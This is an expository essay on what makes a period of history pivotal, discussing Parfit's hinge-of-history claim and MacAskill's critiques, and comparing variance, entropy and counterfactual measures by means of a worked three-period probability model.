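# What makes a period of history pivotal: resolved variance, credit and leverage

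## The hinge of history claim and a small model for testing definitions

The hinge of history claim is that people now live in the most important period of human history, one whose events will largely decide how well the rest of the future goes. The phrase comes from the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017). The dispute over the claim is partly about facts, namely how large the present dangers are and how long their effects would last, and partly about what "important" means. Two people can agree on every fact about a century and still disagree about how important it was, if one counts what the century settled and the other counts what anyone living in it could have done. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, judged that those who make the claim have left their idea of importance unclear, and that the debate needs "greater conceptual clarity" before anything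 else.

### Parfit's claim and two pictures behind it

Parfit returned to the idea over more than thirty years. In "The Non-Identity Problem", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) called the ethics of future generations the most important part of moral theory, "since the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". He gave no argument for this there and moved on to what makes a person the particular person they are. His famous sentence, "We live during the hinge of history," appeared in *On What Matters* (Parfit, 2011). There he supported the claim by pointing to the speed of change since the scientific discoveries of the last two centuries and to the powers people would soon have over their surroundings, themselves and their successors. He called the coming centuries humanity's "most dangerous and decisive period", but said that if people acted wisely they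 would survive it, and their descendants could then spread through the galaxy.

Parfit made his boldest version of the claim in a talk at the Oxford Union in June 2015, which the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) quotes at length in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* By then Parfit thought it fairly likely that there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe. If so, only humans could start a civilisation that fills a galaxy and lasts for billions of years, and the present might be the most critical part of the history of the universe, because "we could blow it, we could end it". In his last volume, Parfit (2017) still held that what matters most now is how people respond to the risks of human extinction.

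As MacAskill observes, Parfit asserts the claim in print without defending it, but the talk does contain one argument. Many dangers, the simplest being a large asteroid, could wipe out a species that lives on one planet, and far fewer could wipe out a species that lives on several, so the most dangerous time for a species is before it spreads. MacAskill replies that the asteroid risk is tiny, about one in a hundred million per year, and that the dangers specialists fear most, above all a hostile superintelligent AI, could reach a second planet too. His reply bears on whether the danger will pass once people leave Earth, not on how great it is today.

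MacAskill identifies two views of history that could lead someone to a claim like Parfit's. Both rest on the longtermist assumption that nearly all expected value lies in the very distant future.

He calls the first the Time of Perils, a phrase he takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. During this period, a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to handle that power. Nuclear weapons began the period, engineered pathogens may prolong it, and it ends when people gain that wisdom or settle enough planets to be hard to wipe out. MacAskill cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the risk of existential catastrophe this century is about one in six. The view requires such a risk to be temporary. If there were a one-in-six chance of extinction every century, humanity would last six centuries on average, and there would be no vast future that depended on the present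 century. If some later century were more dangerous still, it would be a better candidate for the hinge.

The other picture is Value Lock-In, in which a new technology at some point allows the agents then alive to keep their own values in force indefinitely. MacAskill associates this picture with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who identify the technology as AI beyond the human level. In their view, the goals of the first such system, or of the people who control it, would determine what happens to every resource within reach. Importance would then be concentrated almost entirely in a few decades of a history lasting billions of years. The two pictures overlap, since Ord attributes almost two-thirds of his one-in-six risk to misaligned superintelligence. But in the Time of Perils the critical period settles whether there is a long future at all, whereas under Value Lock-In a civilisation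 might flourish for aeons or last just as long under terrible values.

MacAskill concluded in 2020 that the hinge claim, as he formulated it, was quite unlikely to be true. He later told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that he had really changed his view on AI timelines and took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. Anyone who accepts both the lock-in picture and such short timelines has more reason to place the spike close to the present.

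### Settling much and offering much

Neither picture defines "most important". MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the entire future of the human race but had no way of knowing it. That moment mattered a great deal, but a donation to the hunter-gatherer would have achieved nothing in particular, because he or she could not have used it to steer that future. MacAskill is willing to call such a time "pivotal" but not "influential".

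The Time of Perils supplies a case with the same structure, a century with an enormous risk of extinction that nobody could reduce. MacAskill says that such a century would be of historical interest only, with no bearing on what people ought to do. That is right as advice, but a historian on another planet would surely still list it among the centuries that decided humanity's fate.

In an earlier blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill acknowledged that his notion of influence was "bundling two different ideas", how pivotal a moment is and how much people can do about it. He also separated the influence that occurs in a period from the influence one person can have. The 20th century might have been more influential overall than the 17th, but an altruist in the 17th century, with only a fifth as many contemporaries, might have been able to do more.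 MacAskill wanted to know whether people who care about the long-run future should spend their money now or invest it for their successors, and the right measure for that purpose is how much people can achieve by acting in a given period. Parfit may have meant something else, and MacAskill says he was not interpreting Parfit.

Mogensen thinks MacAskill's version of the claim differs greatly from Parfit's. MacAskill's version places present-day people among the most influential of an astronomical number who will ever live. Anyone who knew this to be true would know that humanity was going to survive for a very long time, and would have no reason to worry about extinction this century. For Parfit, however, the hinge is a time when survival is especially uncertain. Mogensen suggests speaking instead of an astronomical *expected* number of future people, so that the claim leaves room for an early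 end. Similarly, a period can settle only what was open when it began, so a definition based on how much of the future a period settles has to specify a moment from which to look forward and what was still possible then.

### Expectation, variance and probability trees

Probability theory offers a way to specify both, and a coin toss can introduce the tools. The expected value, or expectation, is the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities. If a fair coin pays 10 for heads and nothing for tails, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, although no single toss pays 5.

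Variance measures how widely the payoffs scatter around that average. It is the average squared distance of the payoffs from the expectation, calculated with the same weights. Without the squaring, the distances above and below the expectation would always cancel out. For the fair coin, both distances are 5, so the variance is 25. A bent coin that pays the same prizes but lands heads nine times in ten has an expectation of 9 and a variance of 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 9² = 9. Its variance is lower because the result is easier to guess. A coin with two heads has a variance of zero.

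A probability tree represents a sequence of events. Each event is a fork, each branch has a probability, and each complete path ends in a payoff. If a player wins 10 when two fair coin tosses both land heads, and nothing otherwise, the winning path has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the expectation at the start is 2.5. A head on the first toss raises the expectation to 5, and a tail lowers it to 0. The *current expectation* is the average payoff given everything that has happened so far. Before any toss, it equals the probability-weighted average of the values it could take afterwards, which for the first toss is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5. New information can therefore raise or lower the current expectation, but the expected change is always zero.

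### The three-period model

In the model, a civilisation passes through three periods, and the long-run value, V, is a number that measures how well the whole future turns out.

In period 1 a natural hazard ends the civilisation with probability 0.2, and V is then 0. If the civilisation survives, it reaches a political settlement in period 2, which is good or bad with probability 0.5 each. The long-run outcome arrives in period 3, when V becomes 100 with probability 0.9 after a good settlement and 0.3 after a bad one, and is otherwise 0, so the tree has five paths.

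| Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Probability of the path | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard strikes | – | – | 0.2 | 0 |
| Survival | Good settlement | Success | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 100 |
| Survival | Good settlement | Failure | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0 |
| Survival | Bad settlement | Success | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 100 |
| Survival | Bad settlement | Failure | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0 |

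Two paths lead to 100, with a combined probability of 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48, so the expectation at the start is 0.48 × 100 = 48. A result of 100 lies 52 above that figure and a result of 0 lies 48 below it. The total variance is therefore

0.48 × 52² + 0.52 × 48² = 1,297.92 + 1,198.08 = 2,496.

The variance of a quantity that can only be 0 or M has a simpler formula, M² × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of M. Here it gives 10,000 × 0.48 × 0.52 = 2,496 again. The product p × (1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so no model with these two final values could have a variance above 2,500. At the start of period 1, this civilisation's two possible outcomes are therefore almost equally likely.

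The current expectation starts at 48. Surviving the hazard raises it to 60, the average of the expectations after a good and a bad settlement, while extinction reduces it to 0 permanently. A good settlement then raises it from 60 to 90, and a bad one lowers it to 30. In period 3, it moves to either 100 or 0.

All the numbers in this model are invented, and the 20 per cent hazard shows how far they are from the real world. At MacAskill's figure for asteroids, one collision in a hundred million years, a civilisation would have to wait about 22 million years to face a 20 per cent chance of being hit, and even then it might survive the impact. The model doesn't specify how long its periods last, so one could last 22 million years, but the model is not a sketch of actual history. The scale of V is also arbitrary. If success counted as 1,000 instead of 100, the expectation would be ten times as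 large and the variance a hundred times as large, but the same events would matter. Only comparisons between periods are therefore meaningful.

The model borrows from each of MacAskill's pictures. Period 1 puts survival at risk, as in the Time of Perils, though the threat comes from nature rather than the civilisation's own weapons. Period 2 resembles an imperfect lock-in. A settlement that truly fixed the future would replace the 0.9 and the 0.3 with 1 and 0, leaving nothing to be decided in period 3. The periods also depend on one another. A settlement takes place only if the civilisation survives, and a good settlement is valuable only because it improves the odds in period 3. This dependence makes it hard to say which period deserves to be called the hinge.

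There are at least four ways to answer. On the variance view, a period is pivotal in proportion to how much of the uncertainty about V it settles, which is its share of the 2,496. A second view starts from what actually happened and measures how different V would have been if the period had gone the other way. Since several periods may each have been necessary for the same result, a third view divides the credit among them by the Shapley share, a rule from game theory that averages what each contributor adds over every possible order of counting them. The fourth is leverage, MacAskill's influentialness, which is the expected gain in V from one more unit of effort spent directly in the period. The tree doesn't represent anyone's efforts, so calculating leverage also requires figures for how far a unit of effort would shift each probability.

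## The view that a pivotal period settles the spread of outcomes

*A Toy Model of Hingeyness*, a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a tree of years to illustrate the hinge of history. ("Hingeyness" is forum slang for whatever makes a time a hinge.) Each year has a utility, a number for how good it is, and offers two choices that lead to different next years. In the smallest tree, the first year is worth 1. It leads either to a year worth 3, followed by a last year worth 0 or 6, or to a year worth 2, followed by a last year worth 7 or 8. Adding up the years, a whole history is worth between 4 and 11.

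### What a range can and cannot show

The author ended up with four quantities that someone might mean by hingeyness. "Broadness" is the distance between the worst and best totals still possible, which is 7 at the start of this tree. "Reduction" is how much a choice shrinks that distance. Choosing the year worth 3 leaves totals from 4 to 10, which shrinks the distance from 7 to 6, while choosing the year worth 2 leaves only 10 or 11, which shrinks it to 1. "Precipiceness" is how likely the future is to be either very good or very bad, rather than something in between. "Shift", which the author added in the comments, is how far the whole range moves up or down.

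The example of a shift doesn't quite work. The range drops from 10–20 in the first year to 0–10 in the second only because the later range leaves out the first year's value of 10. If we keep counting that value, the range is 10–20 in both years.

Broadness can never grow, because every history that remains possible after a choice was possible before it. A choice can rule out the best or the worst total but can't add a new one. The author at first made an exception for negative utility, and a commenter asked what would happen if one ending had a much wider range than another. Broadness still shrinks if −100 replaces the 0. The possible future totals then run from −96 to 11 in the first year, a distance of 107, and from −97 to 9 in the year worth 3, a distance of 106. If broadness were what made a time a hinge, no later time could be more of a hinge than the first.

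Another commenter thought this missed the point and described a game with four computers. At the start only computer 1 works, and the player can press a button worth 5, which switches on computer 2, or a button worth 3, which switches on computer 3. Computers 2 and 3 offer between 1 and 10. Either button also switches on computer 4, which offers a choice between losing 976,000 and gaining 865,000. The range of possible outcomes is widest before the first press, yet that press hardly matters. A third commenter imagined a tree whose first ten choices lead to 1,024 identical subtrees, and whose eleventh choice determines the outcome.

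Reduction handles both cases. In the computer game, if the player also takes a turn on computer 2 or 3, the first press narrows the range by 2 and the choice on computer 4 narrows it by 1,841,000. But reduction doesn't take probability into account, so it fails in the three-period model. The range of V starts at 0 to 100 and stays there after the civilisation survives period 1 and after period 2, whether the settlement is good or bad, because success and failure both remain possible. Yet the settlement has moved the chance of success from 60 per cent to either 90 or 30 per cent. Whenever the civilisation survives the hazard, reduction assigns all the credit to period 3, and it would do so even if a good settlement had made success 99.99 per cent certain.

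A definition that respects probability has to account for how the odds move between the two ends of the range of outcomes, as well as where those ends are. One commenter proposed doing this by measuring how far a choice changes the probability distribution of total utility, using one of the standard distances between distributions. Variance does something similar more simply, because it needs only the current expectation.

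### Resolved variance

E₀ is the expectation of V at the start, and E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the expectations after periods 1, 2 and 3. The change during period 1 is D₁ = E₁ − E₀, during period 2 it is D₂ = E₂ − E₁, and so on. The *resolved variance* of a period is the average of its squared change over all the ways history could go, weighted by probability. The period's pivotality is its resolved variance divided by the total variance of V.

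| What happens | Probability | Change in current expectation | Squared change | Probability × squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1: hazard strikes | 0.20 | −48 | 2,304 | 460.8 |
| Period 1: survival | 0.80 | +12 | 144 | 115.2 |
| Period 2: good settlement | 0.40 | +30 | 900 | 360 |
| Period 2: bad settlement | 0.40 | −30 | 900 | 360 |
| Period 3: success after a good settlement | 0.36 | +10 | 100 | 36 |
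| Period 3: failure after a good settlement | 0.04 | −90 | 8,100 | 324 |
| Period 3: success after a bad settlement | 0.12 | +70 | 4,900 | 588 |
| Period 3: failure after a bad settlement | 0.28 | −30 | 900 | 252 |

The last column adds up to 576 for period 1, 720 for period 2 and 1,200 for period 3, or 23, 29 and 48 per cent of the total. Period 3 is therefore the most pivotal in this example, though it settles slightly less than half of the total spread.

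The three figures add up to 2,496, the variance of V, and they would add up for any tree. The proof is short. When the last period ends nothing remains open, so E₃ is V itself, and the distance between V and its initial expectation is the sum of the steps in between:

V − E₀ = D₁ + D₂ + D₃.

Square both sides and take the average. The left side becomes the variance of V. The right side becomes the average squares of the three changes, plus some cross-products:

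Var(V) = avg(D₁²) + avg(D₂²) + avg(D₃²) + 2 avg(D₁D₂) + 2 avg(D₁D₃) + 2 avg(D₂D₃).

The cross-products average zero. At the end of period 1, D₁ is a known number. D₂ is still unknown, but its average is zero because the current expectation already equals the average of the values it could move to. Multiplying D₂ by a known number leaves its average at zero, so D₁D₂ also averages zero. This is true however period 1 went, so the average over all histories is zero too. The same reasoning applies to D₁D₃ and D₂D₃, and to any number of periods.

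In the model, D₁ is +12 after survival, and D₂ is then +30 or −30 with equal probability. The product D₁D₂ is therefore 360 or −360, which average to 0. After extinction, D₂ is 0, so the product is also 0.

This makes the changes uncorrelated, but not necessarily independent. In period 3, for instance, the possible changes are +10 and −90 after a good settlement but +70 and −30 after a bad one. The proof still holds because it requires only that the next change averages zero, whatever has happened so far.

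Tracking the remaining variance gives the same numbers. It starts at 2,496. If the civilisation survives period 1, 2,400 remains, and if it doesn't, nothing remains, so the average is 0.8 × 2,400 = 1,920. After period 2 the average is 0.4 × 900 + 0.4 × 2,100 = 1,200, and after period 3 it is 0. The successive drops are 576, 720 and 1,200. A period's average squared change therefore equals the average amount by which it reduces the remaining variance. Although a range can never widen again once it has narrowed, the remaining variance can rise on a particular path. For example, a civilisation with a 90 per cent chance of success has a variance of 900, and a shock that cuts that chance to 50 per cent raises the variance to 2,500.

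### Why the changes are squared

Squaring looks arbitrary, and the commenter's idea of using a distance between distributions seems more natural, at least on its face. The commenter thought the Wasserstein metric was the easiest to use. It measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. When V can only be 0 or 100, this is the size of the change in the current expectation, without the square.

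In the model, the average size of the change is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 48 = 19.2 in period 1 and 24 in each of periods 2 and 3, so the settlement and the final outcome tie on this measure. But the measure depends on how a historian divides the periods. If periods 1 and 2 are treated as one, the expectation goes from 48 to 0, 90 or 30, and the average size of the change is 0.2 × 48 + 0.4 × 42 + 0.4 × 18 = 33.6. That is almost a quarter less than the 43.2 the two periods score when counted separately, although the events are the same. If the changes are squared before averaging, the merged period scores 460.8 + 705.6 + 129.6 = 1,296, which is exactly the sum of the separate scores, 576 and 720.

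The economists Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, proved that this defect is general. They call a measure of information valid if it equals what a piece of news is worth to someone facing some decision. They show that the valid measures are exactly those that meet three conditions: news never contains a negative amount of information, news that doesn't change beliefs contains none, and the order in which someone reads the news doesn't change the total on average. No metric on beliefs meets all three. The historian's chapter break illustrates the problem with order. A person who reads a history of both periods and then a history of period 1 learns nothing from the second book, so the total is 33.6. A person who reads the history of period 1 first gets a total of 43.2.

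The squared change is valid because it corresponds to a decision in which someone guesses V and is penalized by the square of the error. The best guess is always the current expectation, and the expected penalty is the remaining variance. In the model, the expected penalty is 2,496 for a guess made at the start, 1,920 for one made after period 1, and 1,200 for one made after period 2. A period's resolved variance is the amount by which learning how it went reduces the guesser's penalty, on average.

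But there are many valid measures of uncertainty, and whether a period counts as pivotal can depend on which one is used. Frankel and Kamenica show that any concave function of beliefs that is zero under certainty is a valid measure of uncertainty, and that each has a matching measure of information. Suppose someone wins a prize for correctly predicting whether the civilisation will succeed. At the start, the best answer is "no", which is right with probability 0.52. Waiting until after period 1 raises the probability of being right to 0.68, waiting until after period 2 raises it to 0.84, and waiting until after period 3 raises it to 1. Each period adds 0.16, so for this person the model has no hinge.

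So the variance ranking doesn't follow from the probabilities alone. It suits the claim under discussion because that claim is about how well the whole future goes, which is a matter of degree. A penalty that grows with the error takes degree into account, unlike a bet on success or failure.

### The entropy version

Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, also ignores how much the outcomes differ in value, because it depends only on their probabilities. It is the sum of each outcome's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. A period's score is the average fall in the entropy of V, and the scores add up to the initial entropy because entropy ends at zero. The information measure that matches entropy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,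 which averages the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities. Frankel and Kamenica warn that one cannot pair it with variance.

In the model, entropy starts at 0.999 bits and averages 0.777 after period 1 and 0.540 after period 2, so the three periods account for 22, 24 and 54 per cent of the reduction. These shares differ from the variance shares because entropy gives more weight to the last step from near-certainty to certainty. When the chance of success is 90 per cent, 36 per cent of the maximum possible variance remains, but 47 per cent of the maximum entropy. Period 3 often begins in that state, so its share is larger when measured by entropy.

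The measures nearly agree because the model has only two final values. With three, they can disagree about which period deserves more credit. Suppose period 1 decides, by a fair coin toss, whether the future will be worth exactly 50 or will depend on a gamble in period 2 that pays 0 or 100 with equal chances. The expectation stays at 50 whichever way period 1 goes, so its resolved variance is zero and period 2 gets all the credit. The entropy starts at 1.5 bits and falls to an average of 0.5 after period 1, which gives period 1 two-thirds of the credit. The example leaves open whether period 1 is pivotal. Someone who cares only about expected value has no stake in how it goes, because the gamble is exactly as good as the safe alternative. But a historian explaining which of three very different futures came about would give period 1 a lot of attention.

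Entropy is therefore a better measure than variance when the outcomes differ in kind and nobody can say how much better one is than another, as when the question is which of several religions or languages will prevail. It is also safer when the values assigned to the outcomes are little more than guesses. When the values are meaningful, entropy is a poor measure because it ignores how far apart they are. A fair coin toss between futures worth 99 and 100 settles 1 bit, and so does one between futures worth 0 and 100, but the variances are 0.25 and 2,500.

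### Suspense, surprise and the movement of beliefs

Economists developed most of this mathematics to study entertainment such as tennis matches and detective stories. In *Suspense and Surprise*, Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015) asked why people enjoy information that they can't use. They proposed that a moment is suspenseful when the audience's belief about the outcome is about to change a lot, so suspense in their model increases with the variance of the next period's beliefs. A moment is surprising when the belief has just changed a lot, so surprise increases with the distance between the previous belief and the current one.

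They illustrate this with graphs of two semifinals at the 2011 US Open. A line shows each player's estimated chance of winning after every point, and thin tendrils branching off it show what the chance would have been if the point had gone the other way. Federer held match points against Djoković and lost, and both the line and its tendrils swing widely. Nadal dominated Murray from the outset, so the swings are much smaller. On the variance view, history could be graphed the same way, with the current expectation of V in place of the chance of winning and centuries in place of points.

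Suspense as Ely and colleagues define it corresponds closely to resolved variance. They usually take the square root of the variance, but without the root, the expected suspense of a period equals its resolved variance times a constant. They note that an audience may follow only the expected value of some quantity, as a gambler does with his winnings, and say that all their results apply to that case too. Their proof that the variances add up is the one given above. They write that a storyteller has a "budget of variance", which the opening situation fixes, and can only decide when to use it.

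Ely and colleagues assume that doubling the variance in one chapter of a story less than doubles the excitement. A reader therefore prefers a mystery that spreads its variance budget evenly across chapters to one in which a single chapter names the murderer and nothing happens before or after it. In the three-period model, the most suspenseful arrangement would settle 832 in each period. A history with one overwhelming hinge would be duller, although it would settle the same total amount.

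Surprise also differs from suspense in that it measures what happened rather than what could have happened. In period 1 of the model, a civilisation that survives sees its expectation rise by 12, a squared change of 144, while the resolved variance of the period is 576. The resolved variance is larger because it also counts the catastrophe that didn't happen. Survivors who look back only at the small rise may wonder why the period was considered important. Counting outcomes that didn't happen also makes resolved variance harder to observe. For the 2008 primary contest between Clinton and Obama, Ely and colleagues had the daily price of a security that paid out if Obama won the nomination. They could calculate surprise from this single path of prices, but not suspense, because they couldn't use it to estimate what the next day's prices might have been.

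People's feelings seem to follow the definition to some extent. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) describes an experiment that varied how suspense built up in a task based on blackjack, and participants' behaviour supported the theory's explanation of suspense. This finding about card players may help explain why a time of great unsettled danger *feels* pivotal, but it can't show that variance is the right measure of how pivotal a period is.

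A second line of work is about when the identity holds. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, showed that if a person revises beliefs rationally, the expected movement of those beliefs (the sum of their squared changes) equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Their example is the coin game from the previous section, a bet on two heads in a row. The belief starts at 1/4. If the tosses land heads and then tails, it goes to 1/2 and then to 0, a movement of 5/16. Two heads also give 5/16, and a tail on the first toss gives 1/16. The average is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, 1/4 × 3/4.

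They don't pursue an oddity in this example. Of the 3/16, the first toss accounts for 1/16 and the second for 2/16. The rules treat the tosses alike, yet the second is twice as pivotal because it comes second. A commenter on *A Toy Model of Hingeyness* gives a more extreme case. Eleven people take turns playing a 0 or a 1, each seeing the earlier moves, and everyone wins a prize if the number of 1s is odd. If they all choose by tossing fair coins, the chance of winning stays at one half through the first ten moves, and the eleventh player settles all the variance. But all eleven moves affect the count in the same way, and Shapley shares would divide the variance equally among them. On the variance view, order matters because what a period settles depends on what earlier periods have left open.

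Augenblick and Rabin turned their identity into a test of rationality, because beliefs that keep moving without becoming more certain can't all be well founded. In the 2019 draft of their paper, they applied it to more than three thousand forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20 per cent more than their uncertainty fell. Prices on a large sports betting market passed the test almost exactly once the researchers had removed high-frequency noise. The additivity proof relies on a current expectation whose next change averages zero, so the "current expectation" in the definition has to be the coherent one that a probability tree gives. Using the opinions of people like the forecasters instead would credit history with a fifth more movement than there was uncertainty to settle. A separate difficulty is that,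 even with a coherent expectation, the arithmetic is the same whether a period fixes the outcome or only reveals one that was already fixed.

None of these economists wrote about the hinge of history, and there seems to be no published work that defines it as the period with the most resolved variance. MacAskill defined it by leverage. The definition used here combines ideas from three sources. The tree and the idea of measuring how much remains open come from the forum discussion, the budget of variance from the theory of suspense, and the condition on beliefs from the test of rationality. The mathematics is well established, but that doesn't show that the definition captures what people mean by a hinge, which has to be judged by how well it handles cases.

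### Seen from the start and seen from inside

Period 2 has a resolved variance of 720 when calculated from the start, and 900 when calculated by people who have already reached it. For those people, the settlement will move the expectation up or down by 30, and 30² is 900. From the start, there is a 20 per cent chance that nobody will be left by period 2, leaving nothing to settle, so the figure is 0.8 × 900 = 720.

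The gap can be enormous. If the chance of surviving period 1 were 1 per cent instead of 80, the settlement would score 9 from the start and still 900 once reached. When Parfit wrote that we live during the hinge of history, he was plainly writing from inside a period that people had reached. The relevant figure for him is therefore 900, which is 37.5 per cent of the 2,400 still open at that point. But scores taken from inside each period can't be added together across a history. Period 1 scores 576 at its own start, period 2 scores 900, and period 3 scores 900 or 2,100 depending on the settlement, 1,500 on average. The sum is 2,976, which is more than there was to settle. Comparing centuries requires measuring them all from a single date, and anyone making a claim about "our" century needs to say whether that date is now or the start of the history.

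Period 3 is also more pivotal after a bad settlement (2,100) than after a good one (900), because a good settlement leaves less to go wrong.

The share of the variance that a period settles also depends on what can happen later. If the settlement were a true lock-in, the expectation at the start would be 40 and the total variance 2,400, of which period 2 would settle 2,000, or 83 per cent. The hazard and the odds of a good settlement would be the same as before, and period 2 would become the hinge because later events could no longer undo the settlement.

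Sports organisers exploit the same dependence when they award extra points for the last round. In *BONUS! Maximizing Surprise*, Huang, Kong and colleagues (2021) studied how large this bonus should be to maximise surprise, which they measured as the absolute change in belief. A larger bonus makes the last round more surprising and the round before it less so. Once the bonus equals the number of rounds, only the last round matters. They cite quidditch in the Harry Potter books, where catching the golden snitch ends the match and is worth fifteen goals, so most of the play, however skilful, hardly affects who wins. Similarly, a century can be full of events that do little to settle the eventual outcome.

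### Direction, scale and infinite variance

Resolved variance is the same whether the large possible change is a gain or a loss, which some will think a fatal omission. It is 576 for a dangerous period with a one-in-five chance of losing 48 and a four-in-five chance of gaining 12, and also for a hopeful period with those gains and losses reversed. Parfit called the coming centuries both "dangerous" and "decisive", but resolved variance measures only how decisive a period is.

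Resolved variance leaves out direction because the expected change is zero before a period begins, so no period can be good or bad on balance in advance. Once the outcome is known, the signed change, +12 or −48, can be reported beside the resolved variance. Breaking the variance down by branch shows that the catastrophe contributes 460.8 of the 576 in period 1, or 80 per cent. A reader who thinks that a pivotal period must be perilous can therefore require a large resolved variance that comes mostly from the downside, but this adds a condition that pivotality doesn't imply.

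The objection from scale begins with a comment on *A Toy Model of Hingeyness* that utility theory defines utility only up to an arbitrary offset and a positive scaling. Adding a constant to V leaves every change in V the same, and rescaling V leaves the shares the same. When V has only two possible values, any relabelling that keeps success above failure amounts to an offset and a positive scaling, so the shares remain 23, 29 and 48 per cent.

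When there are three possible outcomes, each period's share of the variance depends on how much the outcomes are worth. Suppose the model has a fourth period, in which a successful civilisation either stays at home or spreads through the galaxy, with equal chances. Staying at home is worth 100. If the galactic future is worth 10,000, period 4 settles 65 per cent of the variance. If it is worth only 200, period 4 settles 18 per cent. Both valuations rank the three futures in the same order, and the probabilities are identical. Whether a future with vastly more people is vastly better or only somewhat better is a dispute in ethics, and people on opposite sides of it will disagree about which period is the hinge. The definition can't settle that dispute, but it does show how the dispute affects the answer.

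Infinite variance is the most technical of the three worries, and the most troublesome for anyone who takes astronomically large futures seriously. Suppose that V could be 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on without end, each value a third as probable as the one before. The expectation is 2, but each doubling of V multiplies its square by four and divides its probability by only three, so the average square is infinite, and so is the variance. A period's share of an infinite variance may have no meaning.

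The arithmetic works again if V has a ceiling. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the expected movement of an expectation can't exceed its current distance from the best outcome multiplied by its current distance from the worst. In the model this limit is 52 × 48 = 2,496, and the civilisation's expected movement equals this limit because its only possible outcomes are the two extremes. V has a ceiling if the resources within reach are finite and value can't grow without limit on finite resources.

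The ceiling may not restore much confidence in variance, though. If the list of doublings stops at about a billion, some 94 per cent of the variance comes from values above two million, which have a combined probability of about one in ten billion. Raising the ceiling to a trillion makes the variance roughly eighteen times as large. The most pivotal period would be whichever one settled whether one of these very unlikely values occurred, and its score would depend mainly on where the ceiling was placed. Entropy avoids the problem, since it is about 1.4 bits even without a ceiling, but it ignores how much the outcomes are worth. Average absolute changes also stay finite here, but their totals depend on how the historian divides history into periods.

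## The view that a pivotal period is one that made a difference

When people call a battle or an election decisive, they usually mean that things would have turned out very differently if it had gone the other way. The same test can apply to a whole period. Its *counterfactual difference* is the actual value of V minus the value V would have had if the period had gone differently. On this view, a period was pivotal if that difference was large.

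The view does well in two cases where resolved variance does badly. Suppose the hazard in period 1 of the model had a chance of one in a million instead of one in five, and it struck anyway. The resolved variance of the period would be only about 0.004, but the hazard would have destroyed a future worth 60 on average, and it would be strange to leave it off a list of decisive events. The other case is a period that only reveals what was already fixed. If a secret decision in period 2 determines V and period 3 makes it public, an observer's expectation jumps in period 3, but the announcement made no difference because V would have been the same without it. A counterfactual difference also has a sign, unlike a variance, so it distinguishes a period that ruined the future from one that saved it.

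### Significance, persistence and contingency

The fullest formal treatment comes from MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, who wrote it to accompany MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. They consider one feature of the world, such as a law or a regime, and an event that affected it. Let v be the total value the feature contributes and T the time it lasts. Δv and ΔT are the changes the event made to them, compared with the "salient alternative or status quo". Then:

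Significance = Δv / ΔT

Persistence = T

Contingency = ΔT / T

Multiplying the three factors gives Δv, because all the other terms cancel. Contingency is 1 if the feature would never have existed without the event, and 0 if it would have lasted just as long anyway.

One example is Hitler's appointment as German chancellor on 30 January 1933. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, discuss it using the historian Henry Ashby Turner's account of the thirty days before the appointment. Turner thought that a return to full democracy was no longer possible that month, but that about a dozen men had real choices and could have set up a military regime instead. The Nazi regime lasted twelve years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it did 2 units of harm in each of its first six years and 18 in each of the last six, which were mostly years of war, for a total of 120.

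| If Hitler had not become chancellor in January 1933 | Significance | Persistence | Contingency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There would have been no Nazi regime | −10 | 12 | 1 | −120 |
| The regime would have begun three years later and still fallen in 1945 | −2 | 12 | 0.25 | −6 |

Turner's view of the alternatives fits the first row. In the second row, the appointment added only the three early years and their 6 units of harm. The two answers differ by a factor of twenty, although the historians agree about everything that actually happened.

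Significance also differs between the two rows, which may seem odd because the regime is the same in both. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a second version, in which significance is v/T and contingency is Δv/v. Significance is then −10 in both rows, and contingency is 1 in one row and 0.05 in the other. Contingency is harder to estimate in this version, because it has to cover every way the event affected the feature's value, not only how long the feature lasted.

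A historian who gives each row a probability of one half should expect a difference of −63. To get this from the three factors, MacAskill and colleagues replace v and T with their expected values. The appointment added 7.5 years on average, so significance is −63 / 7.5 = −8.4, contingency is 7.5 / 12 = 0.625, and the product is −8.4 × 12 × 0.625 = −63. They warn against averaging each factor separately and then multiplying, which here would give −6 × 12 × 0.625 = −45.

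Turner's military regime would also have done harm. The framework treats the regime as a separate feature and adds the results, so if the generals had done 1 unit of harm a year for twelve years, the net difference would shrink from −120 to −108. The hard part is knowing what would have happened, and this arithmetic doesn't help with that.

### Three differences along one path

On the most fortunate path in the three-period model, the civilisation survives, reaches a good settlement and succeeds, so V is 100. V would have been 0 if the hazard had struck in period 1, and also if period 3 had ended in failure, so each of those periods made a difference of 100.

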